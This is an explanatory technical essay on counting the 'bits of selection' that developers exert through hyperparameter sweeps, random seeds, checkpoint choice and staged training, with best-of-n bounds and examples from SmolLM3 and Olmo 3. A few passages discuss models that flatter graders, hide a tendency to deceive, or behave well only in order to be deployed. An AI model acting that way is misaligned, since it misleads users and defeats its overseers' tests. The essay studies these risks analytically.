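# Counting the bits of selection exerted by hyperparameter sweeps, seeds and checkpoint choice

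## What does it mean to measure selection in bits?

Bits of selection measure how strongly AI developers filter the models they train. Developers usually train many variants, score them and keep the best scorer. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates they effectively compared, so keeping the better of two models is 1 bit and keeping the best of 64 is 6 bits. The measure follows an older idea in writing on AI, that of rating any goal-directed process by how improbable its results would be if nothing were steering towards them.

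### Training runs and the choices around them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training sets. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a repeated cycle. The system makes a prediction for each example in a batch and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. It then works backwards through the network to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. One such round of changes is a gradient update. A training run is one complete execution of the procedure, from the starting weights to the finished model, and contains many updates.

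Hyperparameters are values that developers set before a run and that the run does not learn, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of every update, and the number of examples in a batch. Developers mostly find good values by trying several. A sweep is a set of runs that differ in their hyperparameters and that developers compare afterwards. To set one up, a developer specifies which hyperparameters to vary, the metric for choosing the best run, and how to search (through a grid of combinations, at random, or with an algorithm that uses earlier results). Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases*, a page in a Harvard engineering handbook, shows a typical configuration file with these entries.

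Two runs with identical hyperparameters still give different models because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. The seed is the number that fixes these choices. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, warns that this randomness alone can often produce statistically significant differences between models with the same settings. A developer who repeats a run with a new seed and keeps the better result has therefore made a selection, even though the method has not changed.

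Selection can also happen within a single run, by choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Google recommends saving checkpoints periodically and picking the best one afterwards, since the last is often not the best when the score fluctuates late in training. Finally, the company tests the model it has kept and decides whether to deploy it or go back and change the training.

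The gradient updates within one run make up the inner loop. The outer loop is the developers' cycle of training, evaluating, choosing and making changes. O'Reilly's *Model Training Patterns* describes hyperparameter tuning as an optimisation method with the whole training loop inside it. Each gradient update has a direction for every weight in the network, but a developer running a sweep has no gradient to follow, only a score for each finished model, or perhaps a few scores and a plot of the loss. Google considers a fully automatic search over all possible configurations impractical because the space is too large for existing algorithms to search efficiently without human guidance.

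### Halvings, bits and optimisation power

A bit is one halving of the possibilities. Six yes-or-no questions are enough to find a marked box among 64, because each rules out half of the remaining boxes, leaving 32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Picking one candidate out of 64 is likewise 6 bits of selection. The number of bits need not be whole, and picking the best of ten candidates is about 3.3 bits. Many papers use nats instead, which measure the same quantity with natural logarithms (base *e*, about 2.718). One nat is 1.44 bits, so 6 bits are 4.16 nats.

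Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, applied this unit to optimisation in general. Take the outcome that some process reached. Collect all the outcomes that are at least as good, and work out what fraction of the whole space they fill, or how probable they are taken together. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the optimisation power in bits:

bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

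A companion post, *Optimization* (2008), goes through the arithmetic. If only one outcome in a thousand is as good as the one achieved, the reciprocal of that fraction is 1,000, and its base-2 logarithm is about 10 bits. A process with 20 bits of power can hit a target that fills about one millionth of the space of possible outcomes.

One of the formula's two inputs is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better. In a sweep, the chosen metric determines this ranking. The ranking doesn't reflect how much better one model is than another, so the number of bits can be the same whether the best model wins by a small or large margin.

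The other input is a base distribution, which gives the probabilities of the results one would get without selection. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, calls it a default distribution and lets it represent what happens if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. The number of bits depends heavily on this choice. In Yudkowsky's example, a Toyota Corolla is extremely improbable compared with all possible arrangements of its atoms, but much less remarkable compared with cars made from the same parts with the air conditioner wrongly assembled.

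The number of bits for a model also depends on the base distribution. Against random weights, any working language model is astronomically improbable, and the inner loop supplies nearly all of the bits. For a sweep, the natural base distribution is narrower. It is the distribution of results from a single run with a random seed and settings drawn in the same way as the others, with no selection afterwards. Skill in deciding which settings to try is already part of this base, so it adds no bits. Yudkowsky similarly observes that people give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, though a chimpanzee might never find it.

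Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems. A sweep is easier to measure because the developers sample the base distribution themselves and can count the samples without knowing the distribution's shape. If the candidates are independent, the best of *n* lies on average in the top 1/(*n*+1) of the base distribution. For 64 candidates that is the top 1/65, which is very close to 6 bits. This is the basis for counting log₂ *n* bits, although the exact formula for how far the choice moves the whole distribution of results gives a somewhat smaller figure.

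A count of candidates measures the work done in a search, whereas Yudkowsky's formula measures how good the result is. One reader's comment on the 2008 post calls the first effort and the second power. The two measures roughly agree when the candidates are drawn blindly from the base distribution, but they can differ when the candidates are chosen more cleverly.

### Sixty-four runs

Suppose a developer tries 16 hyperparameter settings, such as every combination of four learning rates and four batch sizes, and trains each setting with 4 seeds. Keeping the best-scoring of the 64 resulting models is 6 bits of selection, 4 from the settings and 2 from the seeds. This count treats the 64 models as independent, but they rarely are in practice.

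The amount of selection depends on how the developer uses the scores as well as on the number of runs. If the developer averages the four seeds for each setting and then picks the best setting, the choice is among 16 candidates, or 4 bits. Averaging reduces noise in the scores, and the developer isn't selecting individual lucky seeds. Google similarly recommends repeating runs to see how much the best configuration's results vary before adopting it. A release test can add more selection. Picking the best of all 64 runs is 6 bits, and requiring that winner to pass a test that half of such winners would fail brings the total to 7.

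Another 64 runs would also bring the total to 7 bits. Every doubling adds one.

| Candidates compared | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.16 |
| 128 | 7 | 4.85 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 6.93 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 13.86 |

Each additional bit of selection doubles the total number of runs needed. A developer who wanted 12 bits from the example would need 4,096 runs, as many as 64 complete sweeps. *Optimization* suggests measuring a process's efficiency by dividing its optimisation power by the resources it uses. By that standard, keeping the best of many blind tries is inefficient.

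### Why anyone counts

The score in a sweep is a proxy for the quality that developers want. A high score can come from real quality, but also from luck, quirks of the test, or a model's ability to look good to the grader. Weak selection on a decent proxy mostly favors quality, but strong selection picks candidates from the far tail of the score distribution, and their extreme scores may come from something other than quality.

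In a mild example from Google's tuning guide, picking the best run in a sweep tends to weed out runs that overfit, meaning that they get worse on new data as training continues. Anything that hampers training can also reduce overfitting, so the winner may have a learning rate that is too small, which is a bad way to solve the problem. The harm is minor, but the developer can't tell from the score why that setting won, and more candidates mean more chances for such accidents.

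The number of bits limits how much selection can raise the chance of an accidental trait. With 6 bits, the developer gets a model that training alone would produce about once in 64 attempts. If one run in a million has some strange trait, the best-scoring of 64 runs has it with a probability of at most 64 in a million, however much the score favours the trait. At 20 bits, which is equivalent to choosing from about a million runs, that upper limit reaches 1 and no longer offers any protection. So it matters whether developers' choices add up to a few bits or to hundreds, and people who have thought about this start from opposite intuitions.

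One view is that the outer loop is too weak to worry about. Pope (2023) argued along these lines in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, against a popular analogy between AI training and biological evolution. Evolution is an outer loop that acts once per generation, while animals learn all their lives. At two updates per second, a human brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Pope saw no such arrangement in AI, because developers put most of their computing power into one big training run instead of splitting it across millions of small ones. The essay quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which calls extensive tuning at that scale "not feasible" and describes predictions from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubted that all the tuning of GPT-4 had used as much compute as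 the final run.

More recent figures suggest that the outer loop is more than a side expense. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai, over slightly later periods. These estimates suggest that most of the money goes to experiments and other preparatory work, although the spending outside final runs also covers synthetic data and basic research. They do not refute Pope's guess about GPT-4, which is an earlier model.

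The amount spent on runs is a poor guide to the bits of selection, though. Keeping the best of a thousand runs amounts to about 10 bits, whether the runs are cheap or expensive. Someone who thinks selection is negligible can accept every figure in Denain and Wu's estimate and still argue that 10 bits is very little compared with the updates in even one large run.

The opposite intuition starts from what those few bits select for. Gradient updates push a model towards its training objective, which may be predicting text or earning reward on practice tasks. Developers judge the finished model on what they observe. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) list evaluation results, inspections of the model's internals and conversations with it, and argue that selecting on these can work against training. For example, a model that pursues reward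 for its own sake might do very well in training, but developers can reject it if it fails a test in which they offer it high reward for doing something harmful.

Mallen and Shlegeris also warn that the outer loop may favour a model that behaves well only in order to be deployed, if the tests cannot reliably identify such a model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. In such cases, the training score cannot separate the candidates, so developers may have to distinguish between them when choosing a model.

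How much a few bits of selection can do depends on how common a trait is among the candidates, not on the number of weights in the model. Suppose half of all seeds produce a model that flatters its users and half do not, with the same training loss. One bit is enough to remove the flattery, provided somebody tests for it. But if the graders enjoy being flattered, the same bit is enough to ensure that a flattering model ships. If only one run in a million were free of flattery, 6 bits would almost never find it.

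## How far can picking the best of n candidates move the result?

Log₂ *n* bits is a convenient summary of a selection, but it differs slightly from the distance the selection moves the result. We can calculate that distance exactly without knowing how the scores are distributed, as long as the *n* candidates are independent draws from the same base distribution and no two tie.

### The winner's rank

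We can replace each candidate's score with its rank *u*, the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower. A model with a rank of 0.9 scores higher than 90% of single runs. The rank of one unselected run is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original score distribution.

The best of *n* candidates has a rank below *u* only if all *n* of them do, which happens with probability *u*ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the winner's probability density:

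density of the winner's rank = *n*·*u*^(*n*−1)

The rank of an unselected run has a density of 1 everywhere, so *n*·*u*^(*n*−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a result at rank *u*. With 64 candidates, the factor is 64 at rank 1, about 2.5 at rank 0.95 and 0.08 at rank 0.9. It equals 1 at a rank of about 0.936. Results above that rank make up 6.4% of unselected runs and 98.5% of winners.

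The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses all these factors into one number. It is the average logarithm of the factor, with the average taken over the results after selection:

KL = average of ln(*n*·*u*^(*n*−1)) = ln *n* + (*n*−1) · (average of ln *u*)

For the winner, the average of ln *u* is the integral of *n*·*u*^(*n*−1)·ln *u* from 0 to 1. Integration by parts gives −1/*n*, and therefore:

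KL = ln *n* − (*n*−1)/*n* nats

For 64 candidates this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or about 4.6 bits. The divergence is less than log₂ 64 = 6 bits because selection multiplies the probability of a result by the full 64 only at the very top, and most winners rank a little lower. The shortfall is less than 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, for any number of candidates.

### Ties and coarse scores

For years, researchers used this formula as if it were always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound when candidates can tie or repeat one another. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a score that prefers 1. A 0 survives the selection only if all *n* outputs are 0, which has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence is

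KL = ln 2 − *h*(2⁻ⁿ)

where *h* is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in nats of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. This never exceeds ln 2, or 1 bit. The standard formula passes 1 bit at *n* = 5 and then grows without limit. With 64 candidates it gives 4.6 bits, although all the selection has done is turn a coin flip into a near certainty.

When outcomes can tie, the standard formula can overstate the KL divergence but never understate it. Each possible outcome occupies a stretch of the rank scale as wide as its base probability. The formula assumes that the winner's density keeps rising along that stretch, but selection cannot favour one part of a single outcome over another, so the true density there is flat at the average level. Flattening a density in this way can only lower the KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*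 (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound from the data processing inequality, a general theorem that merging or blurring outcomes never increases the divergence between two distributions. The proof starts from continuous random variables, which never tie, and converts them into the actual scores. Ties can appear only in this conversion, which cannot increase the divergence.

The error is often small. Beirami and colleagues show that if no outcome has a base probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2*n*(*n*−1)δ nats. With 64 candidates and no outcome more common than one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. The error becomes significant when *n* is large enough for the best outcome to turn up repeatedly. The formula was loose even at about 20 samples when they had a language model answer prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", which leave little room for variety.

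Two training runs can easily get the same score, even though their weights are almost never identical. A test with 200 right-or-wrong questions has only 201 possible scores, and a release test may have only two, pass and fail. Suppose a quarter of all runs would get full marks and the developer breaks ties at random. Selection then can't exceed 2 bits, even if the developer trains a thousand models, because every run in the top quarter gets the same score.

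### Three quantities that go by "log n"

"Bits of selection" can refer to any of three quantities. They are close for large *n*, but they differ by more than 2 bits for a sweep of 64 runs.

The plain count, log₂ *n*, is the entropy of the winner's identity. Before the scores come in, each of the 64 runs is equally likely to win, so identifying the winner takes 6 bits. This measures the developer's choice, not its effect on the result, so it would still be 6 bits if the scores were pure noise.

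The KL divergence of 4.6 bits measures how far the choice moves the distribution of results.

Yudkowsky's measure depends on the model that actually won. If its rank is *u*, a fraction 1 − *u* of the base distribution is at least as good, so the optimisation power is −log₂(1 − *u*). Its average has a neat form. For a single unselected run, −ln(1 − *u*) follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, like the life of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment and lasts one year on average. The best of *n* runs corresponds to the last of *n* such bulbs to fail. While all *n* are burning, the first failure comes after 1/*n* years on average. The next takes another 1/(*n*−1) years, and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for one more year. The total is the harmonic number:

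*H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* nats

The best of 64 runs averages *H*₆₄ = 4.74 nats, or about 6.8 bits. This is more than the 6.02 bits calculated from the winner's average position, the top 1/65, because averaging the logarithms gives extra weight to the occasional winner that ranks far higher. A single run with no selection still averages *H*₁ = 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, because a random run beats some other possible runs. Subtracting that leaves 5.4 bits for the selection itself.

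| Candidates | Entropy of the winner's identity (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected Yudkowsky measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 64 | 6.00 | 4.58 | 6.84 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 18.49 | 20.76 |

As *n* grows, the KL divergence approaches 1.44 bits below log₂ *n*, and the expected Yudkowsky measure approaches 0.83 bits above it. Log₂ *n* therefore approximates either measure reasonably well in a large search, but poorly when a developer picks the better of two runs.

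The KL divergence is exactly log₂ *n* if a developer sets a pass mark that one run in *n* reaches and keeps training new runs until one reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call the equivalent procedure for a model's answers "rewind-and-repeat". With *n* = 64, every result above the mark becomes exactly 64 times more likely and every result below it is ruled out, so the divergence is 6 bits. The procedure takes 64 runs on average, the same as the sweep, but the developer doesn't know in advance how many it will take. Its winner beats a random run 99.2% of the time, against 98.5% for the best of 64. A developer who doesn't know how rare a pass is can estimate the bits from the number of attempts *M*, because the harmonic number *H* with index *M* − 1 equals the divergence in nats on average. Success on the 64th attempt would suggest 6.8 bits, though a single estimate of this kind is very noisy.

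Mroueh also extended the best-of-*n* bound to Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. At α = 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to the results that selection has made much more likely. The bound is

(1/(α−1)) · ln( *n*^α / (α(*n*−1)+1) )

For 64 candidates, the Rényi divergence is 5.0 bits at α = 2 and rises towards 6 bits as α increases. In the limit, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which selection multiplies any probability, and for the best of *n* that factor is *n*. So log₂ *n* also describes the worst case, and this meaning is the more useful one for safety.

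### The limit on rare traits

The limit on accidental traits follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a single run has probability *p* of producing some trait, such as a hidden tendency to deceive. The selected model can only have the trait if at least one of the candidates has it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. With *n* candidates, the sum is *n*·*p*:

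P(the selected model has the trait) ≤ *n*·*p*

The proof requires only that each candidate had probability *p* of having the trait. The developer may use any test, break ties in any way or pick a model on a whim. The candidates don't have to be independent either, which matters because real ones are often closely related (a later section looks at how closely).

If the candidates are independent and the one with the highest score is kept, selection multiplies the probability density of each result by *n*·*F*^(*n*−1), where *F* is the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than that result (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*). Since *F* is at most 1, the factor is at most *n*, which is the same limit as before.

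If a trait appears in one run in a million, picking the best of 100 runs can raise the probability that the chosen model has it to at most one in ten thousand. The probability gets that high only if models with the trait always score higher than models without it. If the score is unrelated to the trait, the probability stays at one in a million, and if the trait lowers the score, the probability falls.

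Each bit of selection can at most double the probability of any trait, good or bad. A developer with a perfect test for a one-in-a-million trait would need about 693,000 independent runs for an even chance of finding it. A million runs would give only a 63% chance, because the trait might not appear in any of them.

A KL divergence on its own gives much weaker protection. The best of 100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats, or 5.2 bits. Now imagine some other process that gives the one-in-a-million trait a 30% chance and otherwise leaves the base distribution as it was. Its divergence is

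0.3 · ln(0.3/0.000001) + 0.7 · ln 0.7 ≈ 3.53 nats

which is slightly less. By KL divergence the two processes are about equally strong, yet the trait is 3,000 times more likely under the second than selection among 100 could ever make it. The KL divergence is an average, and a process can spend its whole budget on one rare thing. Picking the best of *n* can't do that, because no result gets a factor above *n*. Five bits of selection are therefore safer, as far as rare traits go, than five bits of KL divergence from an unknown source.

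The bound relies on *p* being the same for every candidate. If developers change how they train after seeing the first results, the next candidates come from a new base distribution, in which the trait may be more common.

### How much the score improves

How much the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's depends on the shape of the base distribution, especially its upper tail, so it can't be calculated from the bits of selection alone. The usual assumption is that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, in which case the expected gain is roughly σ√(2 ln *n*).

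This expression is an upper limit, and its proof is short. Let *M* be the highest of *n* scores, measured from the mean, and let *t* be any positive number. The exponential function curves upwards, so e^(*t*·average of *M*) is at most the average of e^(*tM*). That in turn is at most the sum of the averages for all *n* scores, because the winner is one of them and every term is positive. For a normal score, each average equals e^(*t*²σ²/2). So:

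e^(*t*·average of *M*) ≤ *n* · e^(*t*²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives an upper bound of (ln *n*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2. The bound is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *n*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln *n*).

The limit is loose for small *n*. The online reference *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls it "hopelessly inaccurate" there and uses numerical integration to get exact values, such as 1.54 standard deviations for the best of 10 and 2.51 for the best of 100. Mroueh proved a tighter limit: if the tails of the score are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no process can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL), with KL in nats. For a normal score, reaching that limit means shifting the whole bell curve upwards without changing its shape. The best of 64 gains 2.34 standard deviations, close to the limit of 2.52 for its divergence.

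| Candidates | Exact expected gain (in σ) | Limit from √(2·KL) | Limit from √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.06 | 5.26 |

Returns diminish quickly. The first bit of selection, from one candidate to two, adds 0.56 standard deviations, while the seventh, from 64 to 128, adds only 0.25. Going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies the total gain by only 1.5.

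These are averages, and a single search can gain noticeably more or less. Grossmann calculated that the maximum of 1,000 normal draws lies between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above the mean in 95% of cases, so an unlucky search among 1,000 candidates can do worse than an average search among 200, which gains 2.75 standard deviations.

The shape of the score distribution can matter more than the number of candidates. If scores were spread evenly over a fixed range, the best of 64 would average 1.68 standard deviations above the mean, and adding candidates could never raise that above 1.73. If scores followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the best of 64 would average 3.74 standard deviations above the mean, even though the selection would have the same number of bits.

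### From a model's answers to trained models

Much of this work studied a different choice, in which a language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user gets the best one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this set-up to study how optimizing a proxy too hard can damage true quality, which a later section covers. The assumptions are easy to satisfy in this setting because the same model answers the same prompt every time, so each answer is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution.

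The derivation also applies to trained models, not just pieces of text, if each run draws its settings and seed independently from one fixed distribution and the developer ranks the results by a single score. The formula uses only ranks, so it doesn't require the probability of ending up with a particular set of weights, which nobody can calculate.

Random search, in which a developer draws hyperparameters at random from ranges chosen in advance, meets these conditions by design. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) mentions a rule of thumb called the "rule of 59": the best of 59 random settings is in the top 5% with a probability of at least 0.95. This follows from the rank formula, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) estimates the best validation score expected from *n* random settings, so that readers of a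 research paper can see how much of a model's success depended on the amount of tuning.

The developer chooses all 64 combinations in a grid beforehand, so they are not random draws. If the scores had no noise, the same combination would win every time, and the KL divergence from choosing a combination uniformly at random would be exactly 6 bits. Noise from the seeds makes the winner less predictable and lowers the divergence. The assumption of a fixed base distribution does not hold for searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

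The KL divergence also means something different for models than for answers. For answers, it measures how far the distribution of text that users see has moved, and Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept its abilities. For trained models, it measures the shift in the distribution of models a developer might end up with. Two seeds could produce models that behave almost identically, and choosing between them would still count as selection. So 4.6 bits of selection among models may change what users see a great deal or hardly at all.

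The normal assumption holds better for seeds than for hyperparameters. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found roughly symmetrical scores across different sources of random variation, which supports normality but doesn't establish it. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, tested normality directly by retraining an image classifier 128 times at each of eight hyperparameter settings, from good to bad. The error rates were close to normally distributed at every setting except the worst, and the standard deviation was about 0.12 percentage points for the better settings. At that spread, the best of 64 seeds would have an error rate about 0.28 points below average. If the distribution stayed normal that far out, the best of a million would be only 0.58 points below.

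Scores across different hyperparameters behave differently, because there is a best possible setting that no search can improve on. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models with random settings for each of three tasks: training a small language model, adapting an existing one to a reasoning test, and classifying images. They found that the average loss curves upward like the bottom of a bowl as settings move away from the best one, and that seeds add normally distributed noise. This pattern fit the best 34% to 57% of runs, depending on the task.

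In the bowl without noise, the gap between the winner's score and the best possible score shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which a change of settings affects the score. With two effective hyperparameters, each extra bit of selection halves the gap. With four, it removes only 29% of it. Under the normal formula, the gain would keep rising slowly without limit, but a sweep can't improve on the best possible settings, and once it gets there, extra runs can only find luckier seeds.

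## How many candidates do developers compare before a release?

Companies that build large language models make many comparisons before a release, but they rarely put all the candidates into one sweep. They test settings on small models, train one large model with the settings that worked best, train it further in several shorter stages, and then decide whether to release it. The number of bits depends on both how many candidates each comparison has and how the comparisons connect.

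### Nested and successive selection

Suppose a developer trains 64 runs and saves 10 checkpoints from each, for 640 candidates. An automatic test narrows them down to 10 finalists, and human testers choose the winner. The automatic test keeps one candidate in 64, which is 6 bits, and the testers keep one in 10, which is 3.3 bits. Together that is log₂ 640, or 9.3 bits, the same as if a single test had picked the winner. More rounds of judging change how much of the selection each test does, but they can't raise the total, because the winner is still one of the same 640 models. The limit also holds if the winner fails a release test and the developer uses the runner-up instead.

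New training changes the sum. Suppose the developer keeps the best of 64 runs, continues training it in 64 different ways, and keeps the best result. That takes only 128 runs, but any of the first 64 could have won, and each would have had 64 continuations of its own. The final model is therefore one of 4,096 that the procedure could have produced. The limit on rare traits works as before, except that the sum now runs over all 4,096 possible models:

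P(the final model has the trait) ≤ *n*₁·*n*₂·*p*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of candidates in the two stages, and *p* is the probability of the trait in a model that went through both stages without selection. Bits add when the numbers of candidates multiply, so the two stages total 6 + 6 = 12 bits.

Selecting in successive rounds is far more efficient than selecting once. A single sweep of 640 runs gives 9.3 bits of selection, while ten rounds of 64 runs, each starting from the previous winner, give up to 60 bits.

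That figure is an upper limit, and the selection on many traits will be well below it. Selection in an early stage helps a trait only if some sign of the trait already affects the scores then and later training doesn't remove it. If a trait depends entirely on luck in the last stage, only the candidates in that stage count.

### Experiments on small models

Most comparisons happen on models much smaller than the final one, or in much shorter runs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that developing SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion weights, took over 100 ablations, which are trial runs that each change only one part of the training recipe. In the main setup for these trials, a model with 1 billion weights was trained on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The final run used 11 trillion tokens.

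Choosing the single best of the 100 ablations would exert 6.6 bits of selection. But Hugging Face recommends adding each helpful change to the baseline and testing the next change against the updated baseline. A hundred such yes-or-no decisions could in principle add up to 100 bits.

The actual tests suggest much less selection. One compared six designs for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to earlier ones. Two designs did clearly worse and the other four scored about the same, so Hugging Face could choose among those four for efficiency. Narrowing six options to four by score is about 0.6 bits of selection. Hugging Face also tested whether to let the model relate words across unrelated documents that share a training sequence. The results were the same either way, so selection by score added no bits.

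Developers also use small models to find hyperparameters for large ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly a million GPU hours. Their basic grid combined eight learning rates with eight batch sizes. For a model with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text they tried 120 combinations, and picking the best of those would be 6.9 bits. Their aim, however, was a formula for the best settings at any size, which they call the Step Law:

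peak learning rate = 1.79 · *N*^(−0.713) · *D*^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 · *D*^0.571

*N* is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and *D* is the number of training tokens. With a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues did not use this case to fit the formula. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.1% of the best they found by search, while settings from older formulas gave losses 0.4% to 1% worse than the best. Even those differences are small, because the loss hardly changes near the best settings.

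A large model that uses this formula has not undergone log₂ 3,700, or 11.9 bits, of selection, because the developer did not pick it from the 3,700 models. The developer calculates two settings and trains a new model from a fresh seed. Only the settings carry over, not the small models' chance quirks, so selection on small models can affect the large one only through traits that depend on the settings.

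Extrapolating from a formula can give the wrong settings. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tested the Step Law formula on models with fewer than 59 million weights, measured how far it overshot the best settings at 29 combinations of model and data size, and refitted it. A developer who extrapolates to a larger run usually can't afford the same check, because it would mean repeating the full-size run.

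Choosing training data involves still more comparisons. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), an unusually complete account of a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes how the developers chose the proportions of different kinds of text. They trained a "swarm" of tiny models, each on a different mixture, with about five models for every kind of text. With web pages sorted into 24 topics, this means about 120 models. They then fitted equations that predict test scores from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted scores, which need not be one they had tried. This search covers far more than 120 possibilities but relies on only about 120 sets of scores, so neither number is a proper count of candidates.

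Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 data sources for mathematics in 80 short runs and kept five. Picking one of 80 runs would be 6.3 bits of selection, but there are 53,130 ways to choose five sources out of 25, so their choice could be as much as 15.7 bits. The larger number is possible because the tests produced a separate result for each source. It is also the number to use in the limit on rare traits, since any of those 53,130 sets could have gone into the final model.

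Promising sources of all kinds then went into five rounds of longer trials, each of which kept the strong sources from earlier rounds. This is successive selection, although each round passes on a list of data sources rather than a set of weights (a later section looks at changes to the recipe).

### One large run

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The Allen Institute ran it once for the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, so there was one candidate and log₂ 1 = 0 bits of selection.

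Pretraining the large model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days, mostly on 1,024 GPUs. A second run would have taken another six weeks and added only 1 bit of selection. Six bits would have required 64 runs, or nearly eight years on the same machines. The swarm models had 30 million weights each and trained on 3 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to weights times tokens, the large run used nearly two million times as much compute as one swarm model. So the Allen Institute developed the recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the larger one.

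Hugging Face started pretraining SmolLM3 twice, restarting after a trillion tokens because of a problem that the small trials had not revealed. Counting both attempts as candidates gives at most 1 bit, and even this overstates the selection, because the team was fixing a fault rather than choosing between two finished models. The main run took 276,480 GPU hours, and the ablations and debugging took another 161,280, so the main run accounted for 63% of the compute. Denain and Wu estimated a share of 9.6% for OpenAI, but their figure covers a whole company's research rather than one small model.

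A single run can still produce many checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which follows language models through training, lists checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3's training up to step 1,413,814, nearly all at multiples of 1,000. If the Allen Institute saved one every 1,000 steps, there would be about 1,400, and choosing freely among them would exert 10.5 bits of selection.

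Counting every checkpoint as a candidate greatly overstates the selection. The learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining and the model usually improves as it does, so checkpoints from the first half have no realistic chance of being chosen. A developer who always takes the last checkpoint makes no selection. Ettinger and colleagues note that the learning rate also makes it hard to judge a model in the middle of a run. To track the 32-billion-weight model's progress, they averaged the weights of four checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and tested the result.

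### Cheaper stages, more candidates

Developers can compare more candidates after pretraining. The next stage for Olmo 3 was midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens of carefully chosen text. The Allen Institute ran this stage twice in parallel, merged the two models and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint. If it chose among the two models and the merged one, that was 1.6 bits of selection. A further stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, was a single run.

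Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, was the first stage with a proper sweep. The Allen Institute tried four learning rates, or 2 bits, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs together took less than 4% of the GPU hours of pretraining. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the institute swept learning rates here too. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check or please a grader. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory for these later stages is less developed, particularly for reinforcement learning, so they have to find good settings for each new model by experiment. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think.

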